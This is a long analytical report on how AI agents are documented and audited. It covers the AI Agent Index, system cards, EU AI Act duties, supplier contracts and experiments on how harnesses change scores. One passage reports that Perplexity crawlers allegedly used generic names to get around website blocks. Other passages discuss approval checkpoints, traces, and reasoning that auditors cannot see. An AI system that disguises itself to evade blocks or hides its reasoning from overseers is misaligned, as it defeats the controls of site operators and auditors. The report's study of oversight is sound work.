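Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers run their own models. The others depend on a supplier, sometimes with little control over which model they get. HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise platform, uses only OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. A company that builds an agent on Breeze may therefore know that OpenAI supplies the model but not which model produced a particular answer.

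The seven products with an open harness are Alibaba's MobileAgent, Browser Use, ByteDance's Agent TARS, Google's Gemini CLI, n8n, OpenAI's Codex and WRITER's Action Agent. This disclosure is valuable because outsiders can read how the code builds the model's input and when it shortens the history. But the annotators read the documentation of open-source agents, not their code, so the index doesn't show whether the documentation matches the code. An open harness also leaves the operator's prompt, memory and documents private.

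The paper's text gives 20 agents that support MCP, but the bars in its chart by category add up to 25. Both figures count agents that are able to use MCP. Such an agent can connect to thousands of tools, and an investigator needs to know which ones it had at the time under investigation.

The figures on traces cover what users can see, live or afterwards. The detailed traces, which ten agents provide, include the model's visible reasoning as well as its actions. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not determine from public documents whether customers can monitor individual runs. Twelve of the 30 agents either offer no usage statistics or only notify users who reach their limit.

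Approval rules vary by type of product. Three command-line agents ask before they edit files or execute commands, and four browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logins and payments. Users of Comet and Browser Use's agent cannot intervene once a task has started. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a database entry changes, can run without it. If the shop's vendor had used such a platform, the public documentation would have described both possibilities, and the shop would have had to check its own settings to learn which applied to refunds.

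### What a filled field contains

The fields that contain anything are 14 words long on average, so a filled field may still hold very little. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, for example, has this for the three fields closest to a component list:

- Model: any Claude model, with a default that depends on the subscription, or the user's choice.
- Memory: "Hierarchical md memory", followed by a link. ("Md" stands for Markdown, a simple format for text files.)
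- Component access: closed source.

All three count as filled. The memory field gives the form of storage, and the link leads to more detail, but the entry itself doesn't cover any of the questions on Mozilla's card for memory systems, such as how a user can correct a note or what keeps one user's notes from other users. The paper doesn't report how many of the 30 memory entries are more specific than this.

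The entry for ChatGPT Agent is harder to interpret. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* page states that the agent can access chat history and stored memories. But OpenAI launched the agent in July 2025 with memory disabled to prevent attackers from extracting sensitive information, according to Dataconomy's *This is how ChatGPT becomes an agent that can take action* (2025). OpenAI may have enabled memory between July and December, or the entry may describe ChatGPT in general, since the Index has the same sentence for the ordinary chatbot.

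The two entries also have identical model fields, which list GPT-5.1, two variants of GPT-5, and GPT-4o. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced the agent as a new model in the same family as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Again, the entries and the system card could both be accurate for their dates. Someone investigating a run from September 2025 could not tell from either document which model the agent was using or whether it had read a stored note.

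### Empty fields and system cards

The paper and the AI Agent Index website both report 227 empty entries out of 1,350, while press material for the index gave 198. That is 17 versus 15 percent, a difference that hardly affects the overall picture. The distribution of empty entries matters much more. Eight of the 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, and 135 of their 240 entries are empty, or 56 percent. If the 227 and the 135 were counted by the same rule, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries are empty, or 8 percent.

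Enterprise agents have the most gaps in the safety fields (66 percent), followed by browser agents (60 percent) and chat agents (44 percent). Developers disclose no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party tests for 23 agents. Nine agents come with published scores on capability benchmarks, often without any safety evaluation alongside.

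Enterprise vendors such as HubSpot publish security information instead. HubSpot lists certifications for data security and privacy, and states that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results. The certifications are useful to a buyer who worries about data leaks, but they don't measure how often the agent makes errors such as paying a refund it shouldn't.

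System cards come closest to disclosing a whole agent. The paper is inconsistent about how many systems have their own card. It lists four in its findings (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) but only two in a later case study, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The Claude Code entry suggests a possible explanation. For the risks evaluated, internal safety tests, third-party tests and benchmarks, it refers to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. That card has a section on misuse of agents, which could count as an evaluation of Claude Code on a generous reading but not on a strict one. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use also has no entry of its own among the 30 products. If only indexed products are counted, there are therefore three agent-specific cards on the generous reading and one on the strict.

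Claude Code is the only product in the index with information in all eight safety fields, but half of those fields depend on a document about the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that coding harnesses can have several releases a week. A model card doesn't track those releases. Tests of Opus 4.5 inside one harness would be some evidence about Claude Code at the time of testing and weaker evidence three months later.

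OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Agent is an example of a more complete disclosure. It names the agent's main parts: a remote visual browser, a terminal with limited network access, the research function from an earlier product, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI evaluated the agent for false statements, fairness, compliance with its usage policies, resistance to manipulation, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks. The shop's auditor could use such a card to understand the design, but not to explain a particular refund.

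### Earlier and neighbouring indexes

The first AI Agent Index covered 67 systems. *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* (Iyer, 2025) reported that the index's makers described it as the first public database of deployed agents. They found the systems between August 2024 and January 2025 through web searches, academic literature and benchmark leaderboards, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* on that edition.

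Both editions found too little information on safety, but comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved, because the second edition has stricter entry criteria and kept only nine fields unchanged. The editions also cover different kinds of developers. The 2024 edition included agents from academic groups, which answered the researchers' questions more readily, and Staufer and colleagues think this explains why their response rate was lower.

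The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a longer series, scores companies that develop models out of 100. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten companies, which averaged 37, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). These averages don't track a fixed group, because the second edition scored 14 companies.

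This index has three domains: what goes into a model (such as training data), the model itself, and what happens after release. In the 2025 edition, companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but they disclosed less about methods, outside involvement and reproducibility. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The 2025 edition attributes this to big companies wanting to avoid a conspicuously low rank but having little reason to aim for a high one.

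The scores mostly concern the model, which is M in the formula for one step of a run. If the AI company that supplies the shop's model doubled its score, the shop might learn more about the training data and the tests, which could help it choose a supplier. It would learn little about the harness, the tools or the memory notes, since other firms supply those. The fall from 58 to 40 is therefore a bad sign for disclosure about the model, the component with the longest tradition of documentation, but it is little evidence about the rest of an agent.

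### Tools and traces, but rarely recovery or appeal

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined public documents rather than products. They read 63 documents on systems that act beyond a single reply: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They recorded whether each document described each function of the harness clearly, partly or not clearly.

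| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A check independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

(In the third, fourth and fifth rows, the function did not apply to one document.)

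The only clear description of how to contest an action came from a general work on contestable AI, not from a document about an agent. In the coffee machine case, documentation of this kind would say that the agent can pay refunds and that its calls are logged. It would be vague about who can get the 480 euros back, and it would not tell a customer whom the agent had wrongly refused a refund where to complain.

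The contrast between 40 and 1 is partly due to the method. The sample included only documents that exposed at least one mechanism through which the harness mediates the agent's actions, which favours descriptions of tools. The standard for "clear" was also harder to meet in some rows than in others. Naming the agent's tools or files was enough for the first row. For a checkpoint, the document had to place a pause or review before a consequential action, and for recovery, retrying a failed task didn't count. The clear and partial columns together show traces in 60 documents, recovery in 40 and contestation in 29. The order stays much the same, but the gap is far smaller. Authors often mention recovery but seldom explain it.

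Shi and DiFranzo also acknowledge that their sample doesn't represent agent documentation in general, because they chose documents with a lot of detail on how systems run. They note too that one main coder assigned the codes, with no complete second coding to measure agreement. An automatic search for related terms was consistent with the coding, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for words about actions and traces and 0.11 for words about checkpoints, rollback and appeals. The pattern also appeared separately in the research papers and in the other sources.

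The research papers are a reason for caution, though, because a paper that introduces a benchmark has no particular duty to explain how a customer can appeal. Of the 17 other sources, which are closer to what a buyer would read, nine clearly described traces, one clearly described a checkpoint, and none clearly described recovery. Those numbers fit the general finding, but 17 documents of several kinds are too few to show how common the gap is among vendors.

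### True statements and silence

A survey of documents can establish that a developer made a statement, but not that the statement is true. The AI Agent Index contains two examples of statements about web conduct that outsiders could check. Perplexity publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites, but Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many sites, reported undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic names to get around blocks. Anthropic states that its crawlers respect websites' instructions not to collect their pages, but some site operators have reported behaviour that seemed to ignore those instructions. In both cases, a survey's entry for web conduct or identification would be filled in, even though its contents are disputed.

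Website operators could notice the discrepancy because the agents' requests arrived at their servers. Nobody outside the vendor can observe memory or automatic retrieval in a similar way, so a false statement about those could go unnoticed for longer unless someone ran tests designed to expose it. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the index that attached a digital signature to each of its web requests, which lets the receiving site verify that the request came from the agent.

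An empty field is at least as hard to interpret. When Staufer and colleagues report "none found" for an agent's isolation, the developer may have built none, built some without documenting it, or kept the details private for commercial or security reasons. Only one of the five Chinese agents has a published safety framework, for example, but the team notes that the developers may comply with standards they don't document publicly. The survey also covered only English and Mandarin sources, so it could have missed documentation in other languages.

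CISA's distinction between unknown and withheld information would resolve part of this ambiguity, but only the developer can say which applies. The four-week correction period gave every company the chance to do so in confidence, but the researchers received no substantive comments for 26 of the 30 agents.

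## Legal duties to disclose, and the reasons for withholding

A company takes a bigger risk by ignoring a legal duty than by ignoring a researcher's question. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets several duties to document AI systems. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and access to essential services, or built into certain regulated products. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system. In the refund example, the vendor is probably the provider and the shop the deployer, but the shop could become the provider if it had the agent built to order and ran it under its own brand.

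### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which EUR-Lex lists as in force (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the refund agent, kept their start date of 2 August 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a copy of the amended law (*Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*).

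| Provision | What it requires | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | Authorities and certification bodies | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 12 | Automatic logs of a high-risk system | Nobody by default | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 13 | Instructions for using a high-risk system | Deployers | December 2027 or August 2028 |
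| Article 25 | Written agreements with suppliers of parts | The provider of the high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 50 | Notice that people are dealing with an AI | Users | August 2026 |
| Article 53, Annex XII | Documentation of a general-purpose model | Firms that build on the model; authorities on request | August 2025 |

Providers must write the technical documentation before a system reaches the market and keep it up to date. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* allows smaller firms to use a simplified form, which the Commission has yet to establish. Authorities and notified bodies (organizations that assess products before sale) use the documentation to check compliance. Article 11 does not give the public or customers a right to see it.

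The European Commission's *Annex IV*, in its wording from before the Omnibus, requires a provider's technical documentation to describe how the software components feed into each other, how the system interacts with outside software, and how the provider used or modified third-party models and tools. For an agent, that would cover the harness, the connection to the payment company and the existence of a memory store. But the annex doesn't mention system prompts, searchable document collections or memory by name, and its requirements for datasets concern training data. A provider could cover retrieval in one sentence about the architecture, unless an authority demanded more.

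Annex IV also requires a description of relevant changes "made by the provider" over the system's lifetime. The five possible causes of the wrong refund come from the AI company, the shop, the payment company and the agent itself, not from the vendor. The general duty to keep the documentation up to date might cover the new model version, if the vendor knew about it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. The article sets a minimum content only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs are close to a retrieval record, because they have to include the time of each use, the reference database, the input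 that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For any other high-risk agent, the provider has to judge whether an automatic search is a relevant event. Retrieving the wrong document can create a risk, but a provider that logged only tool calls could argue that it had met the article's general wording.

The deployer gets instructions for use under Article 13, but not the technical documentation. In the Act's original wording, these instructions cover the system's capabilities and limitations, human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A deployer with good instructions would know where to look after an incident, but might find that the log lacks the entry it needs.

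### What suppliers owe

A provider can't document parts it has never seen, so the European Commission's *Article 25* obliges suppliers to help. The provider of a high-risk system and each firm that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it must set out in writing the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source parts are exempt, except for general-purpose models.

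*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, explains why this fits agents badly. An agent might connect to a web search service only while it is running. The provider may have no written agreement with the company behind that service, and the company may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The open-source exemption rarely applies, because a web service can be free to use without having an open-source licence.

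Schnurr proposes that the duty should apply only to suppliers with a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Each supplier would then get the information it needs from its own suppliers through existing contracts. This seems more workable than requiring a provider to identify and sign up every firm upstream. But a search service without such a contract would have no such duty, even if its results determined what the agent did. Schnurr also notes that Article 25 largely doesn't address agreements further up the chain. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far suppliers' duties extend, gave support or input to CERRE's series, although Schnurr writes in a personal capacity.

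Logs have the same problem, because Article 19 requires providers to keep only the logs under their control. Schnurr points out that a provider typically has no access to the logs of a service it calls over the internet. A complete record of the provider's own software could therefore omit what happened inside the payment company's systems.

The Omnibus set out what a firm must do when someone else turns its ordinary product into a high-risk one. If the shop reused its agent to screen job applicants, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would then have to hand over sufficient technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for tests. The vendor can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

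The European Commission's *Article 53* applies to developers of general-purpose models even if nobody uses their model for anything high-risk. They must publish a summary of the content they trained the model on and tell firms that want to build on the model about its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information they must give these firms, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, its acceptable-use policies, the maximum size of its input, how it interacts with outside software, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of open-source models must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The list does not require the AI company to record which version answered a given request.

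A vendor that fine-tunes someone else's model, for example on old refund cases, does not automatically take on all the duties of a model developer, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### A refund agent that is not high-risk

Cuatrecasas lists the fields for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as biometrics, employment and migration, and refunds for coffee machines are not among them. If the agent isn't high-risk, the AI Act requires no logs, no supplier agreement under Article 25, and no technical documentation of its system prompt, harness, tools, retrieval, memory, permissions or trace.

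The Act still imposes two duties. The AI company must give the vendor the information in Annex XII, and customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI. The second duty comes from the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The customer would therefore know that an AI had paid her 480 euros, but the AI Act would give her no right to find out what it had read.

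Data protection law requires more disclosure of the agent's memory. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so the coffee machine's owner could ask the shop for the note about her extension. She has no such right to the prompt or the tool description, because they contain no data about her.

One approach in the United States is to regulate the developers of the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model, and the largest must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not require a vendor to list its harness or a shop to disclose its tools and memory notes.

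Some state laws instead require AI decisions to be explainable or contestable, according to *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide for managers (Smith and Luka, 2026). Such a duty doesn't prescribe a list of components, but a firm might have to find out which document or note its agent had used before it could explain a decision. The guide's examples of sensitive decisions are in hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

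### Builders who want transparency later

Evidence about an agent may be missing for reasons other than secrecy. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organization, each of whom had built at least a proof of concept of a multi-agent system and used it in daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had other roles, such as product manager or designer. Three researchers then sorted nine hours of recordings into recurring themes.

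The participants disagreed about what transparency is. Some meant open code that others could run. Others meant a clear statement of what a system can't do, a picture of how the agents communicate, or a log for audits. One developer's list of basics began with what information the agents had fetched and why, followed by how they had picked a tool. Another wanted to know at every moment what information an agent had, because errors could enter there. Both wanted records of retrieval and memory, the parts a component list tells readers least about.

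They also described a conflict between the needs of different audiences. Developers want to see the inner workings so they can find bugs, while users may be better served by a short account of what the system does and how far to trust it. Naik and colleagues warn that the detail developers need can overwhelm users, and that a simplified account can leave out what an auditor needs.

The "catch-22" of the title comes from a single participant, who considered transparency crucial for long-term trust but thought that prospective adopters first have to be convinced that the system works at all. So transparency becomes a requirement only once an organization already relies on the system. Another participant observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong, by which time it is too late to record the run.

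The interviews can't show how common this attitude is. All 13 participants worked for the same employer, and the study collected their perceptions without inspecting their systems. Participants also mostly described tools for their own work, so they had less reason than a vendor to worry about competitors. But the interviews make it plausible that many gaps in an agent's records are due to other priorities rather than concealment, and a law that protects trade secrets more carefully wouldn't close those gaps.

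### The case for withholding, and how far the replies go

A vendor has a strong commercial argument for secrecy. Any competitor can rent the same model, so the vendor's advantage lies in its prompt, its harness, its search settings and its rules for what to remember. These may fill only a few pages and take years of trial and error to develop, yet a rival could copy them quickly. Schnurr adds that performance figures can be commercially sensitive too, and that suppliers who fear vague or excessive duties may keep their products out of high-risk uses. A hospital, for example, might then go without a component that would have helped its patients.

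A vendor could keep its prompt secret by publishing only a hash of it. But correcting a comma and deleting a sentence on late returns would both produce a new hash, so somebody would still have to read the two versions to see what changed. A summary of the prompt would be more informative, but the vendor would write it and might leave out the one sentence that mattered, thinking it trivial.

Disclosure can also help attackers. The shop's component list would show someone planning a fraud that the agent pays up to 500 euros without involving an employee, and that the payment company's server doesn't check for staff approval. Schnurr considers information on robustness and security particularly sensitive for this reason.

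Secrecy is a poor long-term substitute for fixing a weakness, because attackers can find out a lot by trying. Someone looking for a limit between 0 and 1,000 euros could halve the range with each request and find it to the euro in about ten attempts, if they had orders of suitable sizes. This argument against secrecy is weaker while a repair is pending, especially if the repair depends on the payment company and takes three months. During that time the shop could reasonably tell only its auditor about the missing check.

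Personal data raises a harder problem, because the secrecy protects the customer rather than the company. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, who considered it a paradox that the records needed to hold an agent accountable can also become a form of surveillance. A medical agent, for example, has to be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients.

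Hashing is a poor way to protect short personal records. If a memory note always has the form "extension granted until" followed by a date within the next year, there are only about 365 possible notes, so anyone with the published hash can hash all of them and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each note before hashing prevents this, but the vendor must then store those numbers securely and produce them for an audit.

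Removing names and other details from the trace works better when the investigator needs only the policy document or the tool description. It fails when a personal detail may have caused the problem. For example, an auditor can't judge whether the agent misread a note about an extension if the note is blacked out.

Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, role-based access, selective disclosure, and retention rules that separate routine data from evidence. These are directions for research that the workshop did not test. Retention rules will be difficult to get right. In the invented entry for the refund agent, customer notes are kept for 24 months and tool-call logs for 90 days, so for the last 21 months that a note is kept, nobody could use the log to check where it came from. Keeping every conversation as long as the notes it produced would solve this, but it would mean storing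 far more personal data about customers whose refunds were correct.

Finally, a firm may not be free to disclose parts that belong to others. The vendor may have received the AI company's documentation in confidence, and the documents that an agent searches may be licensed from a publisher. Schnurr's chain of contracts would let each owner decide what to pass on. He distinguishes a "push", in which the supplier sends information unasked, from a "pull", in which the customer requests it. The payment company's new tool description calls for a push, since the shop doesn't know to ask about it, while an investigation of one refund calls for a pull. A contract can provide for both, but the supplier can't hand over a log it never kept, and a shop that buys a standard service may have little influence on the terms.

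### Different information for different readers

Most of these objections apply to publication and are much weaker when only an auditor sees the material. Schnurr therefore proposes three channels. General facts, such as a component's purpose and version, could be public. Test results and information about a particular use could go to the customer under a confidentiality agreement. The most sensitive material, such as unfixed vulnerabilities, could go only to a regulator or a trusted third party.

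The third channel has a legal weakness. Article 25 obliges suppliers to inform the provider of the high-risk system, so a supplier that informed a regulator instead might not meet its duty. Schnurr thinks official guidance could resolve this for regulators and contracts could resolve it for private auditors. The Act's trade-secret clause is also oddly narrow, since it covers the duties to new providers and those of product manufacturers but not the paragraph on supplier agreements. Schnurr instead cites one of the Act's introductory recitals for the protection of suppliers' secrets.

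Disclosing an agent's components only to auditors doesn't help everyone. Customers have to trust an auditor's finding of no fault, even though the auditor may depend on the audited company for its next contract. Researchers can't use confidential audit reports to compare agents.

Some readers would have no use for the auditor's file anyway. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that a company should first ask what decision a report is meant to inform. Investors need to know about risks to a company's finances, governments about effects on society and the economy, civil society groups about effects on people, and AI researchers about matters relevant to safety and security. Wallace works at the non-profit Partnership on AI, which Allison-Hope advises. Earlier in 2026, the organization published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose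 about AI in their financial, sustainability and other public reports.

An item belongs in a report for investors if it is "material", meaning that leaving it out could reasonably influence the reader's decision. A missing approval check that led to one wrong refund of 480 euros is not material to an investor in the vendor, but it could well be if it affected 5,000 shops. The investor would then want to know the likely cost and the name of the responsible executive rather than the tool's parameter schema. A report that serves investors well could therefore be useless to the shop's auditor.

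End users have different priorities from developers and policymakers. Smith and Luka's research group at Berkeley surveyed 400 people from these three groups in several parts of the world. Users prioritized citations and sources, privacy information, and indicators of confidence. Developers and policymakers put more weight on training data, independent audits and effects on society. Only 32 percent of end users had ever opened a model card, the document in which developers describe a model. The survey measures what people say they want, and the guide it appears in had funding from Google. But citations and sources correspond to retrieval, and privacy information corresponds to memory. A line below the agent's reply, such as "based on the returns policy of March 2025", would have shown the coffee machine's owner which outdated document the agent had used, without exposing the prompt or anybody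 else's data.

### Which components are hardest to disclose

The table ranks the refund agent's components, from easiest to hardest, by how hard it would be for the shop to give its auditor enough evidence to confirm or rule out each one as the cause of a wrong refund. The order is a judgement, and it would be different for an agent without memory or for an operator that runs an open model on its own computers.

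| Rank | Component | Withheld by choice | Unknown to the shop | Would expose personal data | Changes too fast for a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permissions | Yes: limits help fraudsters | No | No | No |
| 2 | System prompt | Yes: commercial value | Partly: text that the harness adds | Rarely | Rarely |
| 3 | Harness | Yes: source code | Partly: the release in use | No | Sometimes: frequent releases |
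| 4 | Tools | Partly: the code behind them | Yes: changes at outside firms | Rarely | Sometimes |
| 5 | Model | Yes: internals and training data | Often: the exact version | Rarely | No |
| 6 | Retrieval | Partly: search settings | Partly: automatic searches | Sometimes: customer records | Yes: with every edit |
| 7 | Trace | Partly: the vendor's prompt inside it | Partly: suppliers' logs | Yes | Yes: new for each run |
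| 8 | Memory | Partly: rules for what to store | Often: who or what wrote a note | Yes | Yes: possibly every session |

The model ranks only fifth, although it is the best-documented part. The auditor can't learn from a description of its training which version was running on the morning of the refund, and can't test that version if the AI company has since retired it.

The four obstacles need different remedies. A law or a demanding customer can overcome a choice to withhold, so disclosure of the first three components is mostly a matter of bargaining. When the shop doesn't know something, the duty to disclose it has to fall on the supplier, because a duty on the shop would achieve nothing. Personal data requires rules on who may see it and for how long. When components change too fast, the shop needs to keep a record of each run.

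All four obstacles apply to memory to some degree. The auditor would need the note about the extension, the record of the session that produced it, and permission to read that customer's conversation. The shop can get the permission after the refund, but it had to set up the record-keeping before the agent wrote the note.

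## Experiments that change one component at a time

A component that is hard to disclose may not be worth disclosing if it has little effect on what the agent does. Researchers can measure that effect by changing one component, keeping the rest the same and comparing the agent's behaviour. If the shop's agent treats late returns the same way in two different harnesses, an auditor learns very little from the name of the harness. But if the agent gives a refund in one harness and refuses it in the other, someone who knows only the model can't predict what the agent will do.

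These comparisons have to cover whole runs. A researcher can replace the model M and keep the prompt p, but the history hₜ will differ after the first action because it contains the model's own earlier outputs. Each version also needs many runs because the model's outputs are drawn at random.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 percent in the "Standard" harness and 99.9 percent in the "Provider Adapter" harness.

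The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter uses context management that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

The two best scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, so the full results are a better comparison:

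| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

In the Standard harness the effort setting matters a great deal, and in the Provider Adapter it hardly matters at all.

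OpenAI had found a similar effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness and 38.3 percent in OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score and gives no separate score for each change, but its explanation fits ARC Prize's later results.

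Omitting the harness name has already misled readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7 percent. Astra's improvement over Sol was large in either comparison, but part of the published gap came from using different harnesses.

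The Provider Adapter also creates a problem for auditors, because it preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. A record of all the readable text in a run would omit this reasoning, which the model used at every step.

These scores measure ability, so they don't show whether Astra is more likely to exceed its permissions in one harness than in the other.

### How much the harness and the model each matter

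Most other comparisons use coding tasks or a mixture of tasks. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in total, and published the logs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite some of the leaderboard's larger gaps between harnesses, which many researchers call "scaffolds". On a small set of software repair tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent in one harness and 34 percent in another, and GPT-5 at medium effort solved 46 and 12 percent.

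Public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also built three of their own. The minimal one doesn't shorten the context or retry failed tool calls, and the improved one does both. The full one also checks each step, detects repeated loops and can return to an earlier state. They ran three models in each harness, twice on the same 100 coding tasks:

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Range across harnesses |
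|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 points |
| Range across models | 3.0 points | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the variance between harnesses is 7.8 times the variance between models. But they picked models with similar scores on a public leaderboard and made the harnesses deliberately different, which favours a high ratio. They don't claim that the ratio holds generally. In six of nine possible cases, two models swap places when the harness changes. Two of the six depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, a difference of one attempt out of 200.

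Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 runs from a later version of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 harnesses. They asked how well a benchmark's ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and new harnesses. Their measure runs from 0 to 1:

```
reliability = V(M) / ( V(M) + V(M,T)/n + V(M,H)/k + V(E)/(n·k) )
```

- V(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models.
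- V(M,T) is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, and n is the number of tasks.
- V(M,H) is the same for harnesses, and k is the number of harnesses.
- V(E) is everything else, including chance.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain n but doesn't change V(M,H)/k. Even with infinitely many tasks of the same kind, reliability would rise by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

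Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, while the reliability of rankings of model–harness pairs ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. Disclosing the pair is therefore much more informative than disclosing the model, at least about which agent solves more tasks. However, each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, so the estimates for models are uncertain. Hardy and colleagues also found that neither component clearly mattered more overall, with a probability of about 50 percent that models account for more of the variation than harnesses.

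The harness may matter less for some newer models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published scores on software repair. Across harnesses, the scores range from 33.6 to 53.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this isn't a general rule.

### The same score with different failures

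A total score can hide a change in an agent's behavior. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared harnesses on 570 cases, with three runs per case. The model Qwen succeeded in 75 cases only in its own harness, Qwen Code, and in 59 others only in a general harness called Inspect. The totals therefore differ by 16 cases, although the outcome depended on the harness in 134.

On one group of cases, the model GLM acted too early in 66 percent of runs in its own harness and failed to act in 1 percent. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29 percent and failed to act in 37 percent. The overall failure rate is almost the same, but the type of failure would matter to a shop, because an agent that pays before checking causes different problems from one that never pays.

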